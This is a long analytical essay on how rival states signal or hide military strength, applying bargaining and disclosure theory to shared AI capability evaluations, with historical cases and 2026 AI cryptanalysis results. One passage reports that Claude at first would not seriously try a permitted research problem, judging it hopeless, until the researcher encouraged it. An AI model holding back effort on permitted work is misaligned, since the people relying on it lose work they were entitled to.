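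Distance from Constantinople could also reflect other things, above all the Ottoman threat. Tchaouchev considers whether Europeans stopped fighting one another to face the Ottomans, and rejects this explanation using historical evidence and placebo tests, which look for the effect where it shouldn't appear. Even so, the news was about what a type of weapon could do, and a town still had to find out how many cannons its own enemy had. The news also came from a real battle, which is harder for a rival to dismiss than an AI system's score on a simulated network.

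### If rivals can respond to the result

Much of this depends on B making one final offer. But Slantchev and Tarar argued that a second offer needn't help, and Fey finds that this is still true when news arrives between the two offers. Every type of A refuses the first offer and waits, so the risk of war is the same as in the simpler game.

The assumption that A's strength stays the same is more doubtful. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008) models states that choose how much to arm before they bargain. It finds that states have reason to keep one another guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. A test would remove that doubt only until A had time to build something new, which might not take long with AI.

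Rivals may also respond to an accurate test result by taking more risks. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each state chooses how much speed to give up for safety, and a disaster may harm both if the winner has been careless. In the model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are close cut back on safety to get ahead.

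Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, on balance, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except when even a small lead is likely to decide the race. They study the risk of an accident rather than a war, and that risk can arise even if everyone reads the test correctly. A shared evaluation could therefore make bargaining easier but the race more dangerous if it showed two rivals that they were nearly level and each thought a narrow lead would be decisive.

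### Resolve after a perfect test

Even a perfect capability test leaves B uncertain about A's resolve. Suppose the test establishes that A and B each have an even chance of winning. B's cost of war is 0.1, while A's is 0.1 if A is resolute and 0.4 if it isn't. The smallest peaceful settlement A would accept is therefore 0.4 if it is resolute and 0.1 if it isn't.

If B thinks A is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute, its best offer is 0.1. This saves 0.3 if A is irresolute and loses only 0.2 if A is resolute. War then occurs half the time, the same risk as in the original example with no test.

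Uncertainty about strength is still worth addressing. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2010), Fey and Ramsay study what any bargaining procedure could achieve, regardless of who makes the offers or in what order. They require only that agreements are voluntary, so either side can still choose war. Some procedures can guarantee peace if the sides are unsure only about each other's costs of war, but none can if the sides have private information about their strength and the costs of war are low.

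The example shows why costs are easier to deal with. An even split gives a resolute A more than the 0.4 it needs and B more than the 0.4 it expects from war, so both would accept it whatever A's resolve. The perfect test helps by establishing that the odds are even, so the two sides can find such a split. But the test can't make B propose that split when B expects to do better by offering 0.1 and risking war.

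## Why do rivals not simply show each other what they can do?

Fearon shows why a strong A that wants to avoid a war gains nothing by telling B how strong it is. In the offer model, with the original numbers, B offers 0.6 if it treats A as strong and 0.2 if it treats A as weak. If B offered 0.6 whenever A claimed to be strong, a weak A would make the same claim and get three times as much. B therefore learns nothing from the claim and makes the offer it would have made anyway.

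Fearon proves this for *cheap talk*, meaning any announcement that doesn't itself leave the side making it worse off, as long as B doesn't choose its offer at random. One exception is that a side that expects many similar disputes may protect a reputation for honesty. Another is the model in Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010), where cheap talk can change a rival's beliefs about resolve when two issues are at stake.

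In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

### Reasons to mislead a rival

The usual reason to exaggerate is to get better terms or discourage a challenge. But a side may also want to hide its strength, because a rival that knows its plans can prepare for them. Governments also sometimes hide their intentions to avoid looking like the aggressor. In 1914, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria, partly to keep British opinion from turning against him. Concealing this also kept him from asking Britain directly what it would do, and Fearon thinks the British foreign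 secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

A strong side may even want to look weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) begins with China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China had warned the United States not to advance into North Korea, but it had not prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy, and the Americans distrusted the diplomat who carried some of its messages. In late November, the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops faced more than 440,000 UN troops, but China had moved more than 300,000 into North Korea. The troops hid during the day, and any who had to march in daylight were under orders to freeze if an aircraft appeared. Their counterattack defeated the UN offensive.

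The game theorist Thomas Schelling found China's secrecy hard to explain, because a large and visible Chinese force might have persuaded the UN to stop. Slantchev argues that China hid its troops because American aircraft could have destroyed any that were visible. Showing its strength might have helped China prevent the war, but it would have made the war harder to win.

In Slantchev's model, A makes a demand and B accepts or refuses. A refusal means war, but B can pay for extra forces before it fights. Suppose these forces cost B 0.1 and cut a strong A's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.7, but a weak A's only from 0.2 to 0.15. B gains from paying only if it puts the probability that A is strong above one third. A strong A therefore wants B to think it is strong while they are bargaining and weak once they are fighting.

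A strong A therefore mixes its demands. Sometimes it makes a large one, which reveals its strength and leads B to arm if B refuses. At other times it feigns weakness by making the smaller demand that a weak A would make. If war costs each side 0.05 and B starts out thinking that A is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong A feigns weakness half the time. It then hopes B will refuse, since the small demand is worth about 0.48 and a war against an unprepared B is worth 0.85. Slantchev finds that a strong A feigns weakness less often as surprise becomes more valuable, because B then arms on weaker suspicion.

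B therefore can't assume that a rival is weak just because it hasn't shown any strength. A state could keep its best AI system out of a public test, or enter it and let it do badly, for much the same reason that China hid its troops.

### Japan and Russia in 1904

Fearon's main example of a disagreement about strength is the Russo-Japanese War. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and most European observers agreed. At the imperial council that decided on war, on 4 February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately.

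The two estimates added up to nearly 1.5. Under the condition a + b > 1 + cA + cB, that would have ruled out a deal unless the two sides' expected losses from war added up to nearly half the value of the prize. The Russians did not want to fight, because they saw a war in Asia as an expensive distraction. But they expected Japan, as the weaker side, to settle for less, so they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria in the proposals exchanged during 1903.

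Japan had better information. Its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian forces in Northeast Asia, and it knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. That army was relatively untested, so outsiders had little to judge it by. The main exception was Britain, Japan's new ally.

According to Fearon, almost all historians who have studied the case carefully think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had done the same. Japan therefore had a reason to correct Russia's estimate of its military strength. But Russia had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its troops. Explaining how Japan planned to win might have been more convincing, but it would also have helped Russia counter the plan.

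Private information was probably not the only cause of the war. The chief of staff's estimate depended on attacking at once, which suggests that Japan also expected its chances to get worse. Many Russians looked down on the Japanese army, and people can remain contemptuous despite good evidence. However, Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish's suggestion that Japan's secrecy may have encouraged this contempt. Japan still needed a way to prove its strength without revealing how it would use it.

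### Signals that a weaker side would not pay for

To be believed, A can send a *costly signal*, an action that a weaker or less resolved side would not find worth taking. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public threats that would embarrass a leader who backed down.

To be convincing, a signal of strength has to hurt a weak A more than a strong one. A risk of war does this, but burning money does not. In the offer model, a weak A gains 0.4 if B comes to believe that it is strong, because B's offer rises from 0.2 to 0.6. A strong A gains nothing, since it could get 0.6 by fighting. If burning money were the only available signal, the weak A would therefore be willing to burn more of it.

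Suppose A makes the single demand instead of B. If B knew A's type, it would give up to 0.8 to a strong A and up to 0.4 to a weak one. A weak A will be tempted to demand 0.8. If B refuses that demand with probability r, a weak A can expect

0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r,

which is less than the 0.4 it could get safely if r is above two thirds. A strong A still prefers the large demand, because a war is worth 0.6 to it. B doesn't lose by refusing, since it gets 0.2 either way once it knows A is strong. The large demand is now convincing, but the two sides fight in at least two thirds of the crises in which A is strong. A perfect test would have given B the same information without any wars. Fearon makes the general point that costly signals don't usually remove the risk of war and can even increase it.

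*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader who *sinks costs* spends money now that is gone whatever happens later, for example by moving troops to a border. A leader who *ties hands* arranges to be penalised later if they break a promise or fail to carry out a threat. Many real actions do both. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) points out that mobilisation costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. It finds that bluffing is then possible, contrary to models in which the signal has only one of these effects.

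*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) adds *installment costs*, which the sender must pay later whatever it does, and *reducible costs*, which the sender pays at the start but can partly recover through later actions. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four mechanisms to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI |
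|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models; votes in international bodies |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities; licensing rules for algorithms |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now, with some of the cost recoverable | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

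These are mostly signals of intention. A government that spends heavily on a testing facility gives its rivals some reason to think it cares about testing, but reveals much less about what its AI systems can do. CSET also warns that private companies lead much of AI development and may not share their government's interests. A rival could therefore see a company's commitment and still wonder what the state intends. CSET acknowledges that the openness needed to send a signal can conflict with security.

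Signals of intention may be least convincing when the stakes are highest. Patell and Guest (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026) ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk costs would do little to convince them. Both a restrained and an aggressive United States would want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one would have more to gain from getting through the dangerous period safely. It would therefore accept sunk costs at least as large, just as a weak A would burn more money than a strong one.

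Tied hands could work if an aggressor would lose more than it gained by breaking its promise, but that gain might be enormous. A state with overwhelming power may also care little about its reputation abroad. Patell and Guest see more potential in putting assets in escrow, which the United States would lose if it broke its promise, but they doubt that the sums could be large enough to restrain an aggressor. They are more hopeful if rivals aren't sure that AI could give anyone such power, or that the United States would abuse it, because less reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

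### What B can learn from silence

In *verifiable disclosure*, A shows B evidence that B can check, so A can withhold evidence but can't fake it. This can work even if A sacrifices nothing by disclosing. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a salesman with a chart showing that one furnace costs less over its lifetime. A sensible customer would wonder what other charts the salesman had chosen not to show.

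In 1981, the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman separately showed how this suspicion can lead the sender to reveal everything it knows. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, each equally likely, and the two sides settle by giving A a share equal to B's estimate of that chance. If A shows no evidence whatever its chance of winning, B's estimate is the average, 0.5.

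An A with a chance of 0.6 or 0.8 can do better by proving it. Once B expects this, it concludes that a silent A has a chance of 0.2 or 0.4 and lowers its estimate to 0.3. An A with a chance of 0.4 now gains by proving it as well. Only an A with a chance of 0.2 has nothing to gain from proving it, so B can infer that a silent A has a chance of 0.2. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

If unravelling worked between rival states, nobody would need to force them into a shared evaluation, because the stronger ones would volunteer and everyone could draw conclusions about the rest. But DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, review several conditions under which unravelling fails.

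B may not know whether A has any evidence to show. Suppose A has a test result that B could check only half the time, however strong A is. A silent A might then be strong but unable to prove it, so B treats silence as a less reliable sign of weakness. B's estimate of a silent A's chance settles at about 0.43, so an A with a chance of 0.4 does better by hiding its result. This kind of uncertainty seems quite likely with AI, because a government may not have tested its newest system in a way that would convince a foreign rival.

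A may also lose more by disclosing than it gains. If proving its strength reduces A's payoff by 0.15, an A with a 0.4 chance of winning stays silent, because disclosure would raise its share by only 0.1.

Unravelling also relies on strong types gaining from being recognised. They gain nothing from it in the model where B makes the only offer, so even a slight drawback to disclosure would keep a strong A quiet. That silence could lead to war even though B would gain 0.2 from peace and might willingly pay A to reveal its strength if the two could arrange it.

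The feints Slantchev describes also make a state's silence much harder to interpret than a seller's. A seller always wants the customer to think well of the furnace, so the customer can take silence as a bad sign. A state may want its rival to think it is strong at one time and weak at another, so its silence may hide either weakness or strength.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate another failure by adding a weak point to Slantchev and Tarar's model. A's weak point is in one of two places, and B thinks each is equally likely. B doesn't launch a surprise attack on either place, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a correct one. A could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find the weak point, and B would then attack it. A strong A therefore refuses inspection. If B's belief q is low enough,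 B makes an offer that a strong A rejects, and they fight even though A could have proved its strength at any time.

One proposal is for A to make its disclosure depend on B's commitments. Each side hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other side's device. A's device might contain the rule: "If B's device is the one we agreed on, reveal my strength and carry out the settlement. Otherwise, reveal nothing and punish B." The agreed device for B would make an acceptable offer and would not attack the weak point. A can safely reveal everything to that device, because it could not use the information to attack.

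DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium in this setting if every type of each side gets at least what it could expect while the others punished it. So efficient deals that meet this condition are possible, including ones that avoid a war. They build on a 2013 result by Forges, which assumes that players can't verifiably disclose anything and so supports only outcomes where nobody would gain by lying about their type. It also matters that A's device doesn't reveal its secrets to a B that breaks the arrangement, since a better-informed B might be able to avoid the punishment.

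If each program waits to find out what the other will reveal, neither may ever finish. The main proof avoids this by having each device check whether the other is exactly the agreed one, but such a device would reject a slightly different one that behaved just as well. The paper therefore also constructs more flexible programs that always stop running and come very close to the same equilibria.

They present this as an upper limit on cooperation and acknowledge that current systems lack the necessary abilities. Governments are even further from having them, though AI systems that could read each other's code might eventually come closer than governments can. The result solves the problem of private information by assuming that both sides can make binding commitments, which rivals usually can't do either. B's leaders, for example, could promise to ignore a weak point, but they would still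 be free to attack it once their inspectors had found it. The result also shows only that peace is one possible equilibrium, and the two sides would still have to agree on which devices to use.

### Answers that anyone can check

Some demonstrations of AI ability avoid part of Japan's problem because they use tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. RSA encryption, for example, protects messages with a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who can find the primes can read the messages. In 1991, the company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge.

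On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number from the list. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, and anyone with a computer can multiply them to confirm the answer. A sceptical government can therefore check the result without having access to Claude or trusting what Anthropic says about it.

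A machine-checked mathematical proof works in a similar way. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. A rival has to understand the theorem and trust the checking program, but doesn't need to know anything about the AI system that found the proof.

Either kind of result establishes a minimum level of ability, at least for the combination of people, software and computers that produced it. It also keeps the method secret, which Japan would have needed in 1904. But the rival may also want to know about the method and several other things that a correct answer doesn't reveal.

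One of them is how much time and computing power the work took. Weis's page with the factors doesn't say, but *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that it took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs (the chips that run most AI systems) working at once. The factors would have been the same with any number of chips, so they don't reveal how much computing was used. Eisele also reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. This is impressive engineering, but a rival who saw only the factors might have feared a new mathematical method.

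An earlier record shows how little a correct answer can reveal about who or what found it. On 3 September, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number that he said divides RSA-260, a slightly smaller challenge number. Anyone could confirm this within seconds with a single division. Hall reports in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu claimed to have used only "good old paper and pencil", probably as a joke. A colleague suggested that Lu had spent seven months on it without AI, but posts from Cognition's own AI system conflicted with this. The headline of kjfriedo's report, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits GPUs and AI agents. For a time, the public could not tell whether the factor was evidence of AI ability.

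A mathematician who had worked on the previous record, set in 2020, told Hall that factoring RSA-260 should take only about three times as much computing. A rival could reasonably conclude that time and a large budget were enough to do it.

One solved problem also doesn't show how reliable a system is, because people announce their successes rather than the problems the system failed to solve. AISI's test on Zero Energy was much more informative about reliability because AISI reported every completed run. B could learn more by choosing the problems itself and setting a deadline, which would also stop A from presenting an answer it had prepared earlier.

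The largest gap is between the demonstration and a war. According to *New RSA number factored* (2026), a key the size of RSA-260 is about as secure as a 74-bit key in ordinary symmetric encryption, where each extra bit doubles the work of guessing. RSA keys in common use have 2,048 bits and are usually rated at 112 bits on the same scale, so breaking one with the same methods would take hundreds of billions of times as much work. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judges that 2,048-bit keys are still out of reach for ordinary computers. Even a state that could read its enemy's messages would have to turn this into a battlefield advantage before p changed much.

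A lab that found a much faster way to factor large numbers could prove it by publishing the factors of a 2,048-bit challenge number. But the lab might keep quiet to avoid helping attackers, and a government with the method might keep quiet so that its rivals didn't change their encryption. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Scott Aaronson passed on reports in November 2026 that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found such a method. Some people traced the rumour to six AI-written papers from Google, which prove how long the best existing method takes but don't make it faster. Neither the rumour nor this explanation shows whether a lab has a faster method.

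Being able to demonstrate strength can lead to war if some strong states stay silent for security reasons. In the model where B makes the only offer, suppose B initially believes that A is strong with probability 0.75. If nobody can demonstrate anything, B offers 0.6 and there is no war. Now suppose every strong A could prove its strength, but half of them keep quiet for security reasons. In 100 crises, 37.5 strong As and 25 weak ones stay silent. B correctly infers that a silent A is strong with probability 0.6. This is below the two-thirds threshold for offering 0.6, so B offers 0.2, and every strong A that stayed silent goes to war.

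## What does a side lose by revealing its capabilities?

A tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a technique for disabling missiles may not, because the enemy can repair the weakness it relies on. *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, by the political scientists Green and Long (2017), calls a capability *clandestine* if it depends on secrecy in this way. One example it gives is an alleged American programme to stop North Korean missiles with cyber and electronic attacks. If North Korea learned which flaws the attacks exploited, it could fix them and the programme would be largely useless.

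A secret capability can't influence a rival that doesn't know about it. Green and Long compare it to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which could have deterred an American attack if the Soviet Union had revealed that it existed. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, warns that rivals who know little about America's classified weapons may become too confident and start a war. But rivals have little reason to believe an unproven claim about such weapons, and proof may show them how to respond.

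Secrecy can also distort a government's view of its own strength. Green and Long describe classified war games in which most players know nothing about certain weapons except that they supposedly work. One American war-gamer called these weapons "magic pixie dust". In the 1860s, France developed an early machine gun in such secrecy that its army had little chance to work out how to use it. Mahnken reports that the gun made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War.

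### How much A can afford to lose

The *security cost of disclosure* is the fighting strength a side loses when the other side learns something useful from what it reveals. Suppose A and B will fight if A keeps its capability secret. If A proves it has the capability, they can settle, but B learns enough to prepare, which lowers A's chance of winning a war from p to p − D.

A's value from war is p − cA if it stays silent. After disclosure it is only p − D − cA, but a settlement saves the combined cost of war, cA + cB. If A gets a share s of that saving, it gains from disclosing when

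p − D − cA + s(cA + cB) > p − cA,

which simplifies to

s(cA + cB) > D.

Suppose sides A and B dispute a prize worth 1, war would cost each of them 0.1, and a settlement would split the saving evenly. If A would win 70 per cent of the time, war is worth 0.6 to it. Let D be the amount by which revealing its capabilities lowers A's chance of winning. Disclosing and settling is better for A than war only if D is below 0.1. If D is 0.05, A can expect 0.65 from disclosing and settling. If D is 0.15, it can expect only 0.55, so it keeps the secret and fights.

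If B gets the whole saving, as it does when it makes the only offer, s is zero and A won't disclose at any positive D. Even if A gets the whole saving, it will disclose only if D is below 0.2.

B gains whatever strength A loses by disclosing. When D is 0.15, A's disclosure raises B's payoff from 0.2 to 0.45. B would therefore be willing to promise A a share of, say, 0.62 in return for the evidence, which would leave both better off than a war. But once B has the evidence, it can insist on the even split of the saving and give A only 0.55. So a strong A may stay silent partly because of a commitment problem. If D is above 0.2, B would rather fight an exposed A than give A as much as A could have expected from a war without disclosure.

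The condition is harder to meet if silence might not lead to war. Suppose the chance of war is only one in ten, and that A would otherwise get the same settlement without revealing anything. D must then be below 0.01. When war is unlikely, a state might therefore refuse to reveal even a minor secret.

### What makes a secret expensive to reveal

Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that revealing clandestine capabilities can be worthwhile in a long peacetime rivalry, although political scientists had mostly thought that states have little reason to do so. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how easily the state could replace the capability and how well the rival could respond. Both factors affect D in the bargaining model. A loses little if it has another way to do the same job, or if B can't do much with what it learns.

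The United States probably had too much to lose by revealing one of its electronic warfare capabilities. According to East German intelligence sources, it developed a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The programme would have been very valuable in a war, but if the Soviet Union had learned of it, it could apparently have fixed the weaknesses in its systems fairly easily. Green and Long consider this an obvious case for secrecy.

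The United States made the opposite choice in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. This revealed that the Americans could listen to Soviet air defence communications, but the ability was hardly unique. Introducing new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence forces were powerful enough to resist a major overhaul.

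Green and Long's main historical case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States was very good at this, and it kept its ability secret because the Soviet Union might respond by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring then revealed the secret. The Soviet Union made its submarines quieter, and the United States took years to recover part of the tracking ability it had lost. D was large here, although the United States had never chosen to disclose its ability.

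American officials later became more open about the mission. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concludes that a reasonable analyst could have inferred from official statements that Soviet missile submarines were targets. In January 1986 the US Navy published a strategy that included sending attack submarines under the Arctic ice to destroy the Soviet missile submarines. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) describes how longer-range missiles let the Soviet submarines stay near home, where aircraft and surface ships could protect them.

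Green and Long conclude that the submarine case supports their theory. It also shows that a state can announce a mission without explaining how it finds its targets. In the CIMSEC interview *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*, Dismukes finds the timing of the 1986 announcement ironic, because the Soviet Union was just introducing submarines nearly as quiet as American ones. Whatever the Navy intended, a state gives up less by revealing a secret that is about to lose its value.

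A rival may also copy what it sees. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange that includes Green and Long, discusses the risk that clandestine technology will spread. Copying could be worse for A than a countermeasure, since B would gain the capability and might pass it on to states outside the original dispute. The D in the model includes only what A loses against B. A method that A could easily replace may also be easy for others to copy, so A can lose more by disclosing it than Green and Long's two conditions suggest.

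### Showing the effect and hiding the method

Holmes argues that states can reveal some information and hide the rest. The Pentagon defines a capability as the ability to do something, not the equipment that does it, so a navy could show that it can hit ships from a great distance while hiding the missile's technical details.

The United States did something similar with stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect. Mahnken traces how the secret came out in stages. The American press reported on the research in 1975, and the defence secretary announced the technology in August 1980, partly to answer criticism over a cancelled bomber. The F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, was operational by 1983. In 1986 the next defence secretary was reluctant to use it against Libya because doing so would have revealed its existence. The Pentagon showed it to the public in November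 1988.

American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to respond slowly to stealth aircraft. A 1985 estimate judged that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to them for at least a decade. Green and Long add that the United States apparently fed Soviet spies misleading details, so that the Soviets would know stealth worked but not how to defeat it. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

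Secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the cost of the next stealth aircraft, the B-2 bomber. Stealth also cost the Soviet Union money. After the F-117 entered service, Soviet spending on air defence rose by 8 per cent a year. Mahnken sees this as a benefit, since money spent on radar could not go to offensive weapons. He uses *selective disclosure* to mean revealing a capability in order to provoke a response, and suggests that governments consider five things first:

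- how much the rival thinks the capability matters
- how the rival's bureaucracy will react
- how quickly the rival can counter it
- how much effort that will take
- how easily the state revealing it can move on to something better

These questions make sense if the aim is to make a rival waste money. A shared evaluation has a different aim, which some of Mahnken's advice would undermine. He suggests hinting at weapons that may not exist, to make rivals less confident. In the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984, the United States tested an interceptor meant to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. The test directors planned to set off an explosion that would look like a hit if the interceptor came close, but the first three attempts missed by too much. For the fourth, they dropped the explosion and illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor to find, and officials announced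 a success.

Soviet leaders took the American missile defence programme seriously, though the rigged test was only one possible reason. The Pentagon abandoned the deception, partly because exposure would have damaged Soviet belief in American technology. An honest demonstration also depends on that belief, and a rival that knows about the rigged test has good reason to ask who controls the target in the next one.

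Experts also disagree about when to reveal a capability. Mahnken thinks peacetime is usually better, because a new weapon is unlikely to override the political pressures driving a crisis. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen 2024) uses a formal model to argue that revealing a capability during a crisis can sometimes help. Doing so can replace direct military pressure, make a reckless rival more cautious, or offset setbacks in another war that have made a state look weak.

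The disclosure inequality gives some support to each view. War is more likely in a crisis, so A has more to gain from proving its strength. B has less time to prepare, but also less time to check the evidence. In peacetime B can check the evidence properly, but it can then spend years developing a countermeasure. A state might therefore agree in peacetime on how to run a shared evaluation but wait for a crisis before revealing its most sensitive results, if it trusted the arrangement to work quickly enough.

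### What an AI evaluation can leak

A rival can learn something useful from even a bare score for an AI system. Reports usually contain more than a score, and the rival may learn much more from the details that make the score convincing.

| What B learns | What B could do with it | How A could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the system fails at | Direct the conflict towards those tasks | Improve the system |
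| How testers got the best from it | Get more from its own systems | Develop better methods |
| Flaws the system found in other software | Repair them, or exploit them against others | Find new flaws |
| The time, money and computing it used | Estimate how many such operations A can run | Build more capacity |
| That a result is possible | Work on a problem it had thought hopeless | It probably can't |

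Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes how Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital communications secure. Each of the two main results cost about $100,000. For one of them, Anthropic also published verbatim the messages its researcher had sent to the model.

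Those messages illustrate how *elicitation*, the effort to get a system to show its full ability, can leak, because a rival lab could copy the approach in an afternoon. The researcher asked Claude to improve on the best attack against a weakened version of a widely used encryption standard. At first Claude wouldn't seriously try, because it judged improvement impossible. The researcher explained that models tend to give up on such problems and need encouragement, and Claude then reorganised its own work to look for new ideas. It had the main idea for the improved attack after three days of work and three more short messages.

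The story also suggests why news of a result can help a rival even without any details. Claude had to be pushed to work on a problem it considered hopeless, and human researchers also avoid such problems. After a public success, a rival knows that the effort could succeed. It may start sooner, spend more and persist longer, although it still has to find the answer.

The computing cost of a single test is less sensitive than the costs of a series. A rival can infer from the low cost of a run in AISI's Zero Energy test that money would hardly limit the number of attempts. If a state also revealed how many systems it could run at once, the rival could begin to estimate the size of a real campaign.

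Military AI may be especially hard to test without revealing other information. *Dual Use Deception* argues that proving one thing about any technology closely integrated with a country's armed forces or economy can expose other capabilities. For example, an inspector who watches an AI system plan an operation might also learn what intelligence the planners have. Arms control has long had the same problem.

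### HAWK and the findings of December 2026

Anthropic's other main result in July was an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers and was a candidate for an American standard. It had survived two years of expert review before Claude, working with one researcher for about 60 hours, found the attack, which effectively halved the strength of its keys. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, before publishing. According to Ivezic, they withdrew it the day after publication.

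*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, explains why the attack on HAWK was easy to verify. Anthropic could share the code, and anyone could run it on a weakened version of HAWK and see within hours that it worked. But sharing the code also reveals the attack. Publishing the factors of RSA-896, by contrast, did not reveal the method used to find them.

Less complete results may force a side to disclose even more. Anthropic's attack on the weakened encryption standard was far too slow to run, so researchers could check it only by studying the method. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. A foreign government would presumably want full access to the reasoning so that it could do the same.

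Revealing the attack on HAWK gave up little because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. The attack had no military value, and HAWK's designers could abandon it immediately. Publishing the attack gave away one flaw but left Claude's ability to look for others intact. This suggests a way for a state to demonstrate a clandestine ability without losing much of it. The state could have its AI system attack something unimportant and reveal the result, while keeping secret any flaws in the systems its rival uses. The rival would still have to judge whether an AI system that broke a proposed standard could also break older, better-studied ones.

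The same kind of research has also produced findings that would be much more damaging to reveal. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

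The findings don't affect the American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies described them as no immediate threat to the public. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive communications, had urged a faster move to the newer standards, as *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported on 2 December. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

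Green and Long's two conditions help explain why the companies revealed that the weaknesses existed but not what they were. Two companies had found weaknesses separately, so a foreign lab might well do the same, and the secret might not last. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, so defenders needed an early warning. But the details would have helped attackers straight away, before most users could protect themselves. A government that wanted to exploit the weaknesses against a rival would benefit from the slow response, because its advantage could last for some time after the announcement. But its own country's systems probably rely on much of the same cryptography.

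The partial disclosure left outsiders unsure how serious the weaknesses were. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards. They also hadn't said whether the weaknesses broke those standards completely or only made their mathematical foundations less certain. Some people online feared that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

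Green and Long worried that a rival would dismiss a claim it couldn't check, but in December many people believed far more than the companies had claimed. A rival government that dismissed the findings might demand too much in a crisis. One that imagined the United States could already read all its messages might feel pressure to act before the American advantage grew. The evidence that would correct either mistake is what the companies have the strongest reasons to withhold.

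## What does the record of arms-control verification show?

Arms control gives rivals a reason to let each other see military secrets. Two states that agree to limit their weapons save money and may avoid a war, but each needs to know the other is complying. Inspectors who check this may also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states seldom agree to such limits. They start from a puzzle much like Fearon's. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, even though rivals could in principle have agreed to the settlement an arms race would lead to and saved the money.

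A state can prove that it isn't building a weapon by letting its rival inspect, but proving its resolve or overall strength this way is much harder. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states don't simply allow inspections to ease fears of secret cheating.

### Two requirements for a deal

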